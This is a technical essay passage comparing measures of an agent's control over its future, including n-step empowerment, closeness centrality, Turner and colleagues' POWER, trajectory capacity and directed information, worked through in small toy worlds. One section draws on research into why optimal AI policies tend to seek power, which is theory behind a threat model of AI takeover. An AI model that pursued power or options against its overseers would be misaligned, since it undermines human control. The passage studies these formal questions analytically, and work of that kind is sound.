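Defenders of short horizons can reply that an agent does not need to see everything. A small n keeps the measure local and easy to calculate. Two early studies suggest that nearby options are often a fairly good guide to the rest of the world, though they may sometimes be a poor one.

For every cell of the maze, Klyubin and colleagues calculated the average length of the shortest path to all the other cells. A low average helps an agent that may have to go anywhere, but calculating it requires a map of the whole maze. This average was roughly anti-correlated with 10-step empowerment, so cells with high empowerment tended to be close to the other cells. Klyubin and colleagues show this in a scatter plot but give no coefficient. The test is also less demanding than it looks, because an agent starting from the best position can reach 85 of the 100 cells in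 ten steps. They expected the two measures to diverge if a predator entered the maze. Average distance would then be little help, but empowerment could take account of the danger because it falls to 0 when the agent dies.

*On Preferred States of Agents* (Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) tested the idea on much larger worlds using closeness centrality, a measure from the study of networks. The paper represented each state as a node and each action as a link to the next state. A node's closeness centrality is 1 divided by its average distance from all the other nodes. A state that is on average 20 steps from the others has a centrality of 0.05, and one that is 10 steps away has 0.1. Like average distance in the maze, closeness centrality is a global property.

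One of their worlds was an infinite grid with a box that the agent can push and sense. According to Anthony's thesis, which reprints the paper, they needed a finite piece of this world to calculate centrality, so they put the agent on top of the box and followed every possible sequence of 30 actions. This produced a network of 419,121 states. They then compared the centrality of different positions around the box with the agent's empowerment there over 3, 5 and 7 steps. Networks built from 20 and 25 actions gave nearly proportional centralities, so cutting off the infinite grid probably didn't create the result. Anthony later built the network from two other starting positions and found the same pattern.

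Empowerment and centrality rose together wherever the box was within reach. Anthony and colleagues, who also present this relation in plots, call the correlation very strong. With a longer horizon, the relation began to hold farther from the box.

Their other world was an artificial network of 400,000 nodes, a few with many links and most with only a few, as on the World Wide Web. They built it by adding one node at a time and linking each to three existing nodes, favoring those that already had many links. Over two steps, empowerment correlated strongly with centrality among the well-connected nodes but barely distinguished the remote ones. Three steps gave an even stronger correlation. By seven steps the agent could get almost anywhere from almost any node, so nearly all nodes had the same value, whereas seven steps on an open grid reach only 113 cells. How many steps is too many therefore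 depends on how the world is connected. In this network, the horizon that suited the central nodes did not suit the remote ones.

These correlations are not very surprising, because in a deterministic world both measures depend on the same distances between states. Empowerment counts the states within n steps, and centrality averages the distance to every state. Anthony and colleagues, who used centrality as a "sanity check" on empowerment, acknowledge that a version of centrality restricted to nearby nodes would probably have correlated just as well.

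A later experiment offers some further support for short horizons. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* compared two simulated balls, one following a policy trained on 10-step empowerment and the other a policy trained on one-step empowerment added up over time. The two balls spent their time in very similar places. But the second policy also had to look ahead, because adding up the values over time makes later states count too, so the result doesn't show that one step of foresight is enough.

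### The box beyond the horizon

Anthony and colleagues found a relation between empowerment and centrality, but they also found that it does not hold in the box world when the box is too far away to reach within n steps. With a horizon of 5, an agent six cells from the box and an agent sixty cells away both have 5.93 bits of empowerment, so the measure does not show either agent which way to go. Centrality still distinguishes these positions because it is calculated from the whole network.

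Anthony and colleagues suggest that an agent in an unknown world should start with the lowest possible n and, if it finds nothing it can influence, raise n or explore at random. This would help an agent that is just out of reach of the box, but not one choosing between the near fork and the long corridor. At n = 1 that agent already finds four options in the near fork, so it has no reason to look further and would never discover the sixteen rooms.

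A horizon long enough to include a box may still be too short. In the thesis, Anthony imagines dozens of boxes spread evenly around the middle of the grid. The most central position is in the middle of the boxes, but an agent that can reach only the nearest box within its horizon would find equal peaks of empowerment, one near each box. It could settle at any of them and have no reason to move toward the centre.

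Salge and colleagues conclude that a short horizon may be informative about the whole world only if that world is fairly uniform. If a distant region follows different rules, there may be no sign of it within the horizon. They did not know of even a partial characterisation of the worlds in which local empowerment reflects global structure. An agent that relies on a short horizon therefore assumes that its world is one of these, and it can't check that assumption without looking further ahead.

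## What does empowerment miss by ignoring the agent's discount rate?

A reward-seeking agent's discount rate γ sets how much the distant future matters to it. In *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) object that empowerment ignores this rate. They wanted to know whether agents with very different goals would all tend to seek power, so they needed a measure of control over the future that didn't depend on any one goal, and empowerment was an obvious candidate. In Appendix A of the revised paper, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, they reject it because the choice of horizon is arbitrary and the result ignores γ. They give three small worlds as counterexamples. In the back-and-forth world, empowerment has no limit as the horizon grows, and the other two worlds have the same empowerment at every horizon. Turner repeated the argument almost word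 for word in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

### The same place for a patient and an impatient agent

Two school-leavers with the same trades and courses open to them have the same n-step empowerment for every n, even if one needs a wage this month and the other can afford a long course.

Turner and colleagues give a small example. In one state, the agent must wait a step before choosing among three permanent outcomes. In another, it can choose between two permanent outcomes immediately. If the rewards are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of three is worth 3/4 on average and the best of two is worth 2/3, but the agent that waits averages only 1/2 on the first step. The state with three outcomes is therefore better on average if the discount rate γ is above 2/3 and worse if it is below.

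One-step empowerment is higher in the state with two outcomes, at 1 bit compared with 0. At any longer horizon, the state with three outcomes has higher empowerment, at 1.58 bits compared with 1. Each ranking suits some agents, but no single horizon n gives the right ranking for both an agent with discount factor γ = 0.5 and one with γ = 0.9.

### Two outcomes and one choice

The other counterexample would be a problem even for someone who knew the right horizon. Turner and colleagues draw two worlds in which the agent passes through a black state and then reaches a red one. In a small version of each, the agent moves from the start to one of two black states, b₁ or b₂, and then to one of two red states, r₁ or r₂, where it stays permanently. In the tied world, b₁ leads only to r₁ and b₂ only to r₂. In the free world, the agent can choose either red state from either black state.

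In both worlds, the agent could be in either of two places after one step, and in either of two places after two or more steps. Its empowerment at the start is therefore 1 bit at every horizon. But in the tied world, one choice determines both where the agent is after one step and where it is later, while in the free world the agent makes two choices.

The difference matters to an agent that cares about both outcomes. Suppose b₁ and r₂ each have a reward of 1 and all other states have 0. In the free world, the agent can visit b₁ and then settle in r₂. In the tied world, it can do only one of these. At γ = 1/2, the single visit to b₁ is worth 1/2, and so is the permanent stay in r₂, because 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. The agent therefore gets a total of 1 in the free world and 1/2 in the tied world.

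Empowerment does differ between the two worlds one step later, when an agent that has reached b₁ has 0 bits in the tied world and 1 bit in the free world. An agent that recalculates its empowerment at every step would therefore notice that the tied world had closed off its options, but too late if it had to choose between the worlds at the outset. The tied and free worlds also differ in how many whole paths they allow, which is why Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring trajectories might repair empowerment.

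An earlier version of their paper similarly objects that any measure that counts reachable states ignores how often, or for how long, the agent can be in each one. Suppose an agent at a junction can wait there, go up or go down. In one world, it can stay in either of the other two places permanently. In a second world, the agent slides down from the upper place after one step and then stays at the bottom. Because the agent can delay its move, it could be in any of the three places at any chosen time in either world, so its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits at every horizon. But it can remain in the upper place only in the first world.

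### A measure based on value

Turner and colleagues propose a different measure, which they call POWER. It is the average value that an agent could obtain from a state if it might have any of many goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The average is over reward functions R drawn from a distribution that the analyst specifies. V\*(s, γ) is the largest expected total discounted reward that any policy could collect from state s under R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent is already there and cannot control that reward. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front rescales the weights to add up to 1.

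POWER is measured in units of reward rather than bits, and it lies between 0 and 1 if every reward does. An agent with no choices gets the average reward because it can't choose anything better.

All the examples here use independent rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of one such number is 1/2, and the average of the largest of k is k/(k + 1). The near fork, with its four permanent rooms one step away, therefore has a POWER of 4/5 = 0.8 at every γ. In the long corridor, the agent gets an average reward of 1/2 on the first step and on the second, and from the third step on it has the best of sixteen rooms, worth 16/17. Its POWER is

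(1 − γ) × 1/2 + (1 − γ)γ × 1/2 + γ² × 16/17 ≈ 0.5 + 0.441γ²

which exceeds 0.8 only if γ is above about 0.82. An agent with γ = 0.5 does better on average at the near fork, and an agent with γ = 0.9 does better in the long corridor.

In the free world, the agent can separately choose the better of b₁ and b₂ and the better of r₁ and r₂. Each choice is worth 2/3 on average, so POWER is 2/3 whatever γ is. In the tied world, the agent has to choose between two complete routes. At γ = 1/2, the passing state and the permanent one have equal weight, so each route is worth the average of two random rewards. The expected value of the better route is the mean, 1/2, plus half the average gap between the routes. For two single rewards, the average gap is 1/3, which gives 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. For two averages of two rewards, it is 7/30, because averaging makes the routes more alike. POWER is then 1/2 + 7/60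 = 37/60 ≈ 0.617.

The table gives these values at several discount rates, together with those for the back-and-forth world.

| State | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | Limit as γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near fork | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Long corridor | 0.610 | 0.857 | 0.932 | 0.941 |
| Start of free world | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Start of tied world | 0.617 | 0.651 | 0.665 | 0.667 |
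| Hall in back-and-forth world | 0.611 | 0.588 | 0.584 | 0.583 |
| Left room in back-and-forth world | 0.556 | 0.579 | 0.583 | 0.583 |

The gap between the free and tied worlds is largest at γ = 1/2 and shrinks to zero as γ approaches 0 or 1. A very impatient agent cares almost only about the black state and a very patient one almost only about the red state, and each can get the state it wants in both worlds. Turner and colleagues prove that a strict difference exists for every γ between 0 and 1 when all states draw their rewards independently from the same distribution. But at γ = 0.99 the difference in this example is less than 0.002, so the counterexample matters little in practice for very patient agents, at least with only two successive choices.

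In the back-and-forth world, an agent in the hall can choose the better of two rooms at every odd step but has no choice at even steps. The hall's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which converges to 7/12 ≈ 0.583 as γ approaches 1. The hall has higher POWER than the rooms at every γ below 1, because an agent there gets to choose one step sooner, whereas empowerment reverses their ranking each time the horizon grows by one step. At γ = 1/2, POWER is about 0.70 in the slippery world and 0.75 in the world where the agent can stay anywhere.

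Letting γ approach 1 brings back some of the trouble with an unlimited horizon. In the maze, an agent that hardly discounts can go to the best of the 100 cells and stay there, so in the limit every cell has the same POWER, 100/101. The differences between cells shrink gradually as γ approaches that limit. Turner and colleagues prove that two states which can each reach the other in one step differ in POWER by at most (1 − γ)/γ, so neighbouring cells of the maze can differ by no more than about 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

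POWER treats delay more sensibly than empowerment does. With an unlimited horizon, empowerment ranks a million-step corridor leading to five rooms above a nearby fork leading to four. POWER ranks the corridor higher only if the discount rate γ is above roughly 0.9999999.

### What POWER takes for granted

The average over goals requires a distribution of goals, and changing that distribution can reverse a ranking. With evenly spread rewards, the long corridor ranked above the near fork once γ exceeded 0.82. If each state instead has a reward of 1 with a probability of 10%, and otherwise 0, good outcomes are rare, so having many candidates matters more and the threshold falls to 0.58. If the probability is 90%, four rooms almost always include a good one, and the threshold rises to 0.9995. An analyst who uses POWER therefore has to defend a choice of distribution over goals, which empowerment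 does not require.

Turner and colleagues answer part of this worry by proving results that hold for most distributions in the following sense. If any bounded reward distribution is rearranged among the states in every possible way, at least half of the rearrangements that give the tied and free worlds different POWER favour the free world. A distribution can still be tailored to favour the tied world, such as one that always gives a reward of 1 in r₁ of the tied world and 0 everywhere in the free world.

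Drawing every state's reward independently also makes POWER depend on how finely the analyst divides the world into states. The ten switches with their indicator lights therefore still score higher than the valve that controls the flood. If an agent can set any of the 1,024 patterns of lights in one step and keep it, and each pattern has its own random reward, its POWER is 1,024/1,025, compared with 2/3 for the valve. The analyst can avoid this by using a distribution in which the lights make no difference to the reward, but somebody then has to judge which differences matter.

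Another assumption is that the agent always acts optimally. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has the reader buy the winning lottery ticket, yet it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. They illustrate this with a world where the number of actions is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. Half the actions at the start lead left and half lead right. On the left, half the actions lead to one permanent outcome and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third outcome, one to a fourth, and all the others to a fifth.

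If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. But an agent that learns by trying actions will almost certainly never find the two special actions on the right, so it can reach only one outcome there, worth 1/2 on average, and does better on the left.

Turner and colleagues therefore define a suboptimal version of POWER, which replaces the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows for each reward function and discount rate. If the agent starts by acting at random, its suboptimal POWER for γ = 1 is 1/2. This rises to 3/4 once it knows how to reach every outcome except the two hidden ones, and to 5/6 with full knowledge. The correction is sensible, but it requires a description of what the agent would do for every goal it might have, which may be hard to obtain.

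Empowerment has the same defect here because its maximum also covers every action, including ones the agent would never discover. It therefore gives 1.58 bits on the right and 1 bit on the left. Subjective empowerment, which is based on the agent's own beliefs, could correct this.

POWER is also a weaker guide to what agents will do than its name suggests. It applies to an agent that is placed in a given state and might have any goal. An agent that starts elsewhere with a particular goal may have good reason to avoid the state with the most POWER. In an example from Turner and colleagues' Appendix B, a very patient agent can move to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or to one with 2/3. For two thirds of the goals it might have, the best first move is to the state with less POWER, which leads to fewer final outcomes but offers a more direct route to most of them. According to the first version of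 the paper, someone randomly "airdropped" into the world with a random goal should prefer the state with the most POWER, while an agent with a fixed starting point may do better with a shorter route.

Turner and colleagues conclude only that POWER suits Markov decision processes better than empowerment does. In these standard models of reinforcement learning, the agent observes the complete state of the world. POWER as they define it does not account for limited sensors, so the patient who unknowingly makes one of his own neurons fire could gain POWER by doing so if the neuron's states had different rewards.

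### Is γ less arbitrary than n?

If the discount rate γ belongs to the agent, using it is no more arbitrary than using the agent's list of actions. For example, if a program learned by maximising rewards discounted at 0.9, that γ determines which of its prospects are good for it, and the analyst can look it up. Turner and colleagues' objection is strongest in such cases, because an analyst who sets the horizon n without regard to γ ignores available information.

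Many of the agents that empowerment was designed for have no discount rate. A bacterium, for example, has no reward function to discount. Interpreting γ as the probability of surviving each step might give such agents a value for it. An animal with a 2% risk of dying at each step would have γ = 0.98, whether or not it represented rewards. This works only if the risk is constant. Where the danger depends on what the animal does, as it does near a predator, the possibility of death belongs in the description of the world, not in the discount rate.

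If the analyst has to choose γ, that choice is as arbitrary as choosing n. Someone who wants to rank the long corridor above the near fork can choose γ = 0.9 instead of n = 3, and someone with the opposite preference can choose γ = 0.5 instead of n = 1. The discount rate has one practical advantage, because POWER changes continuously with it. Raising γ from 0.80 to 0.85 increases the long corridor's POWER from 0.78 to 0.82, whereas raising n from 2 to 3 increases its empowerment from 0 bits to 4. An analyst who knows γ only roughly can therefore get a roughly correct value of POWER, although the ranking of two states with similar values may remain in doubt. For the tied and free worlds, the ranking is the same at every γ between 0 and 1, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a value.

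Deriving the horizon n from γ, by setting it to the average length 1/(1 − γ), would not make empowerment account for delay. For an agent with γ = 0.75, the horizon is four steps, and empowerment ranks the long corridor above the near fork, by 4 bits to 2. But POWER at γ = 0.75 is about 0.75 for the corridor and 0.8 for the fork, so with evenly spread rewards the agent would on average do better at the fork. The four-step horizon is long enough to include the corridor's sixteen rooms, but empowerment does not discount them for the two steps of waiting. No rule for choosing n could distinguish the tied world from the free one either, because their empowerment is equal at every horizon.

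Empowerment researchers do not appear to have answered Turner and colleagues directly. The closest thing to a reply comes from Schneider and colleagues, who use a discounted sum over many horizons with a discount factor λ. They write that λ resembles the γ of reinforcement learning but has a different purpose and is not equivalent to it. Their λ sets how much the longer horizons count toward the measure, and it need not match how much the agent cares about the future. Researchers could therefore use λ = 0.99 to evaluate the empowerment of an agent whose γ is 0.5, which is the kind of mismatch that Turner and colleagues object to.

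## Does it help to measure policies and whole paths instead of fixed plans and end states?

Along with their objections, Turner and colleagues suggest repairing empowerment by measuring the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to the whole trajectories that stationary policies produce. This would replace the open-loop plan at the channel's input with a policy, and the single sensor state at its output with the whole path. The first change matters only in worlds with chance, but the second matters in deterministic worlds too.

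### Plans that cannot react

Suppose an agent acts twice, and its first action has no effect. The agent then sees a coin land on 0 or 1 before it takes its second action. The final state is 0 if the second action matches the coin and 1 if it differs (the exclusive-or of the two).

An agent that has to fix both actions in advance has no control over the final state. Whether it plans a 0 or a 1, the final state is 0 half the time, so its 2-step empowerment is 0 bits. An agent that can look at the coin has four policies for its second action.

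| Policy | Final state if the coin shows 0 | Final state if the coin shows 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy the coin | 0 | 0 |
| Do the opposite | 1 | 1 |

The first two policies are the fixed plans. Each of the other two produces one final state with certainty, so an agent that chooses between them with equal probability sends 1 bit.

This bit can't be measured from the actions alone. If the reacting agent picks a target state at random, its second action is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the target, because the coin is random too. The mutual information between its actions and the final state is therefore still 0. A record of its coins, actions and final states would look the same as that of an agent pressing buttons at random. To measure closed-loop empowerment, which allows for reactions, one has to use the policy as the input or change the measure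 of information.

In a footnote to their survey chapter, Salge and colleagues guess that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios and would make the calculation much more complex. They are right about the complexity. With five actions and a sensor that has two readings, a five-step policy must specify an action for each of 31 possible histories of readings, so there are 5³¹, or about 4.7 × 10²¹, policies, compared with 3,125 fixed plans.

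Their guess about the size of the effect is more doubtful. Later in the same chapter, they report that Philippe Capdepuy found an example in which feedback increases empowerment. In his doctoral thesis, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010), Capdepuy explains when this can happen. Feedback does not increase the capacity of a memoryless channel, one in which each use is independent of the earlier ones. But an agent's world usually has memory, since each action changes the state in which the next one takes effect.

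In a deterministic world, the guess is correct. An agent that knows its starting state can foresee everything it will observe, so a fixed plan can produce any path that a policy can. Many of the early examples, including the maze and the box, were deterministic.

In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) built a noisy world in which reacting matters a great deal. A narrow corridor leads to an open square patterned like a chessboard. On cells of one colour, only left and right are safe, and on the other colour, only up and down. Any other action sends the agent to a corner where it is stuck for a long time. Safe moves also sometimes fail and leave the agent where it was.

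An agent that checks its position before each move can always choose a safe one, while an agent that follows a fixed plan will make a wrong move right after the first failed move. If one move in ten failed, a 6-step plan would avoid the trap 59% of the time and a 20-step plan only 14%.

Gregor and colleagues calculated the exact open-loop empowerment for horizons of 1 to 6 steps. It was low in the square and fell as the horizon grew, so an agent seeking it would stay in the corridor. With policies that could react, the agent learned to reach places all over the square. Measuring only fixed plans therefore underestimated the agent's control and ranked the corridor above the square, where a reacting agent has more options.

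In another experiment, the world pushed the agent in a random direction after each step. The table gives the effective number of states the agent could reach.

| World | Steps | Fixed plans | Reacting policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid, size 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Open grid, size 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, size 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

In the last row, reacting raises empowerment from about 2.2 to 5.5 bits. These figures come from a learning algorithm that *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) shows is biased in noisy worlds and can fall short of the maximum, so the exact values are uncertain, but the gap is large. Gregor and colleagues compare an agent without feedback to someone who drives across a city by following a list of movements fixed in advance, and they conclude that researchers should not use open-loop plans even to measure empowerment.

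### Directed information

Ordinary mutual information can also overstate control when an agent reacts to what it senses. Suppose the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and copies it with its next action, which has no effect on anything. Its actions and sensor readings then share 1 bit, but none of it is control, because the coin influenced the action.

In 1990, the information theorist James Massey defined a quantity that avoids the mistake. Directed information adds up, for each moment, how much the actions so far reveal about the next sensor state beyond what the earlier sensor states already revealed:

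I(A → S) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁)

Here Aₜ is the action at step t, Sₜ is the sensor state that follows it, and the sum runs over all steps. For the agent that copies the coin, both terms are 0, because the first action doesn't affect the coin and the second doesn't affect what comes next. In the exclusive-or world, the first term is 0 and the second is 1 bit, because anyone who knows how the coin landed can tell the final state from the action.

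Directed information is never larger than the mutual information between all the actions and all the sensor states, and the two are equal if the agent receives no feedback. In the copying example, the bit that directed information leaves out flows from the sensor to the action. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) uses directed information from sensors to actions to measure an agent's plasticity, and treats directed information as the proper starting point for empowerment too.

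Capdepuy brought Massey's measure into the study of empowerment. He notes that Klyubin had already reached an equivalent quantity without knowing Massey's work. Capdepuy's version can use the final state alone or include the intermediate states, but the rest of his thesis doesn't use feedback over several steps.

*A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) extended empowerment to whole trajectories and to policies that react to observations, with a formula that calculates the directed information step by step. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a similar definition, following work by Stas Tiomkin and colleagues. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) presents a more general definition alongside the older formulas. Instead of one horizon, the analyst chooses four numbers, which set the first and last action and the first and last observation.

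### What the agent could do and what its skills do

No program can try every policy in a large world, so researchers train a limited set of skills. A label Z tells the agent which skill to follow, and the label serves as the channel's input. The difference between potential and effective empowerment then becomes important in practice. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues, who credit the distinction to Capdepuy, define the two for a starting state s as

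effective: E(π, s) = I(Z; S₊ | s)

potential: E(s) = max over π of I(Z; S₊ | s)

where π is the set of skills and S₊ is a future state.

The near fork leads to four permanent rooms. If an agent there has one skill for each room and uses them equally often, its effective empowerment is 2 bits. If two of the four skills lead to the same room, the agent ends up in that room half the time and in each of two others a quarter of the time, so its effective empowerment is 1.5 bits. If the agent has only one skill, its effective empowerment is 0 bits. Its potential empowerment is 2 bits in all three cases.

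In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues describe potential empowerment as a radius. Each policy produces a distribution over future states. The centre is the distribution whose distance to the farthest of these is smallest, and that distance is the potential empowerment. At the near fork, the centre gives each of the four rooms a probability of 1/4, and a distribution that puts the agent in one room with certainty is 2 bits away. A set of skills that maximises effective empowerment reaches the outermost distributions, which here are the four that each put the agent in a single room.

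Learned skills therefore give only a lower bound on a state's potential empowerment. Gregor and colleagues argue that options the agent cannot learn are useless to it. In their view, it should seek the states where it expects to have the most control after learning, which may not be those where it has the most control now.

### Counting whole paths

Using policies that react to what happens doesn't help distinguish the tied and free worlds, because both are deterministic. The worlds differ in whether the agent's first choice also determines its second. Measuring the whole path shows this difference, while measuring the state at any single time does not.

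Without chance, the reasoning that reduced end-state empowerment to a count of reachable states applies to paths as well. If there are N distinct paths of length n,

trajectory capacity = log₂ N

The tied world has two paths, b₁ then r₁ or b₂ then r₂, and the free world has all four combinations. Trajectory capacity is therefore 1 bit in the tied world and 2 bits in the free world, at every horizon of two or more steps. This answers Turner and colleagues' objection that empowerment cannot distinguish the two worlds.

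One can also calculate trajectory capacity one step at a time. If the agent observes the complete state,

Cₙ(s) = max over p(a) of [I(A; S′ | s) + average of Cₙ₋₁(S′)]

where S′ is the next state and C₀ is 0. The agent gets credit for its influence on the next state and then for its influence from there on. In the tied world the second term is 0, because the agent has no choices left after the first. In the free world it is 1 bit.

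Counting paths also helps with long horizons. In the back-and-forth world, end-state empowerment in the hall alternates between 1 and 0 bits forever, but the number of paths doubles each time the agent leaves the hall. Starting from the hall, the agent has 2 possible paths at a horizon of one or two steps and 4 at a horizon of three or four. The total in bits has no upper limit, but its average per step converges to half a bit. The hall also never falls behind the rooms, since its total is 1 bit higher at odd horizons and equal at even ones.

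Claude Shannon solved the general counting problem in 1948, when he worked out the capacity of noiseless channels that allow only certain sequences of symbols. A square table can represent the world, with a 1 wherever one state can directly follow another and a 0 elsewhere. If the agent can get from any state to any other, the number of paths grows at each step by a factor that on average equals the table's largest eigenvalue. The rate in bits per step is the base-2 logarithm of that eigenvalue. In the back-and-forth world, the eigenvalue is √2, so the rate is log₂ √2 = 1/2 bit per step.

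The rate is the same for every state in such a world, but the totals can still rank them. When the agent may also wait in the left room, end-state empowerment is 1.58 bits in every room at horizons of four steps or more. But after seven steps there are 75 paths from the left room, 61 from the hall and 33 from the right room. As the horizon grows, the left room's trajectory capacity stays about 0.32 bits above the hall's, and the hall's about 0.85 bits above the right room's. A long horizon alone therefore doesn't make trajectory capacity equal across the states of this world.

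Measuring whole paths also helps when a single observation reveals little about the state of the world, because a path can distinguish two situations that look alike at the end. *The Journey is the Reward* (2019) trains an agent to produce distinguishable trajectories partly for this reason. This approach assumes that whoever reads the path (the agent itself, in the original definition) remembers all of it.

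### Credit for fidgeting

Suppose an agent is shut in a room with two cells and can stay where it is or switch cells at every step. It has two paths after one step, four after two and 2ⁿ after n, so its trajectory capacity is n bits. At the near fork there are only four paths, one for each permanent room, which gives 2 bits at every horizon. From the third step on, the agent shut in two cells has more trajectory capacity than the agent choosing among four rooms. After 100 steps it has 100 bits, even though it can only ever be in one of the same two cells.

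If every action leaves a distinct trace in the path, trajectory capacity is the same in every state, as empowerment was in the maze with a sensor that recorded the agent's actions. On an open grid, each of the five actions leads to a different cell, so trajectory capacity is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits per step wherever the agent starts. A prisoner who can only play one note per step on a five-key piano, and hear it, also gets 2.32 bits per step. Trajectory capacity therefore has the same trouble distinguishing a prison from an open field as one-step empowerment does, even with a longer horizon.

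Salge and colleagues describe a related difficulty with measures that include the intermediate readings, which they call "interleaved empowerment". They caution that such a measure partly captures the richness of the action history. In the exclusive-or world, for example, even an agent with a fixed plan has 1 bit if the output includes the coin, because anyone who saw both the coin and the final state could work out its second action. The agent still can't influence which final state it gets. The bit measures how well the path identifies the agent's actions, which in a noisy world can be more than the agent's ability to bring about a result it chooses.

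### Restricting the agent to stationary policies

Turner and colleagues' suggestion limits this growth by allowing only stationary policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. In the back-and-forth world, such a policy always goes left or always goes right. That leaves two paths from the hall, so the trajectory capacity is 1 bit at every horizon.

In the two-cell room, a stationary policy picks one action for each cell, which gives four policies. If the agent stays in its first cell, its choice for the second cell never matters, so the four policies produce only three paths: stay forever, switch once and then stay, or alternate forever. The room's trajectory capacity is therefore log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, correctly below the near fork's 2 bits.

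The table compares the measures, in bits, at a horizon of 10 steps. The last column gives POWER at γ = 0.9 for rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In the two-cell and three-cell rooms, the agent can stay where it is or move to any other cell in one step.

| Start | End state | Path, any action sequence | Path, stationary policies | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near fork | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |
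| Long corridor | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.86 |
| Tied world | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Free world | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Hall in back-and-forth world | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.59 |
| Left room in back-and-forth world | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Two-cell room | 1 | 10 | 1.58 | 0.67 |
| Three-cell room | 1.58 | 15.85 | 3.46 | 0.75 |

The last row shows that the restriction reduces the credit for fidgeting but doesn't remove it. With three cells there are 11 stationary paths, most of which involve moving in circles, so the room again ranks above the near fork, by 3.46 bits to 2. An agent that wants to be in the best available place would do better at the fork on average. Turner and colleagues point out that, in a pair of states like the two-cell room, no reward function makes alternating for ever the only best policy, but trajectory capacity still counts it.

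The limit also depends on using deterministic policies, as Turner and colleagues do in most of their paper, because only these are finite in number. A stationary policy that chooses by coin toss in the hall is a third behaviour, which a long path would almost certainly distinguish from always going left or always going right. Capacity then approaches 1.58 bits. Biased coins add more behaviours that can be told apart as paths get longer, so with random policies the capacity again grows without limit, though much more slowly than with free action sequences.

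Counting paths does not resolve the objection, in the earlier version of Turner and colleagues' paper, that a count of states ignores how long the agent can remain in each. Suppose the agent can never return to their junction after leaving it. It can leave in either direction at any of n steps, or not at all, so there are 2n + 1 paths of length n both in the world where it can stay at the top and in the slippery world where it slides down. With stationary policies, each world has three paths. The count gives "up, then down for ever" the same weight as "up for ever", even if the agent would like to stay at the top.

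Delay doesn't lower the score in any of these versions. At every horizon, trajectory capacity equals end-state empowerment for both the near fork and the long corridor. The step-by-step formula adds the agent's later influence to its current influence at full weight, so an agent with γ = 0.5 and an agent with γ = 0.99 get the same score in every state.

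## Does discounting over many horizons remove the arbitrary choice?

An analyst can account for delay by considering every horizon and giving distant ones less weight. One recent construction adds up empowerment over all horizons. Another measures the agent's state once, at a random time. Both correct some faults of a fixed horizon, but they replace the number n with a rate that someone still has to choose.

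### Adding up the horizons

Schneider and colleagues define discounted empowerment as

E_λ(s) = E₁(s) + λE₂(s) + λ²E₃(s) + … + λᴴEₕ₊₁(s), with h = H

where Eₙ is ordinary n-step empowerment, λ is a number above 0 and at most 1, and H is the length of an episode, after which the simulation starts again. They claim that this makes it unnecessary to find a horizon that suits the environment.

The total depends on how many horizons it includes. With λ = 0.95 and no limit on the number of horizons, the total for the near fork is 40 bits, although the agent there can never send more than 2 bits to any single later moment. Multiplying the unlimited sum by 1 − λ makes the weights add up to 1, which turns the sum into a weighted average over horizons. The values below use this average, which ranks states in the same order as the unlimited sum.

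The near fork has 2 bits at every horizon, so its average is 2 bits whatever λ is. The long corridor has 0 bits at the first two horizons and 4 bits at all later ones, which together have a weight of λ². Its average is therefore 4λ², which is 1 bit at λ = 0.5 and 3.24 bits at λ = 0.9. The corridor has a higher average than the fork when λ² is greater than 1/2, or when λ is above about 0.71.

The sum also distinguishes a prison from an open field. At λ = 0.5, the middle of a 3 × 3 room averages 2.75 bits and the field averages 3.40. The field scores higher at every λ above 0, because even a small weight on the longer horizons is enough for the walls to lower the room's average.

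The episode length H brings back a cut-off, which matters if episodes are short. With ten horizons in the sum, the corridor overtakes the fork at a λ of about 0.72, almost the same as with an unlimited number. With five horizons the threshold is about 0.85, and with four the corridor never overtakes the fork.

### Reading the state at a random time

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues keep a single reading of the state but let chance decide when it happens. At every step the reading takes place with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise the agent carries on. Counting from the first step, the probability that the reading comes at step t is

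P(T = t) = (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹

which is called a geometric distribution. The average waiting time is 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ sets the timescale. The input is a skill Z, and empowerment is

E(s) = max I(Z; S_T | s)

with the maximum over all sets of skills and all probabilities of using them. One can think of S_T as the place where the agent would be if something stopped it without warning.

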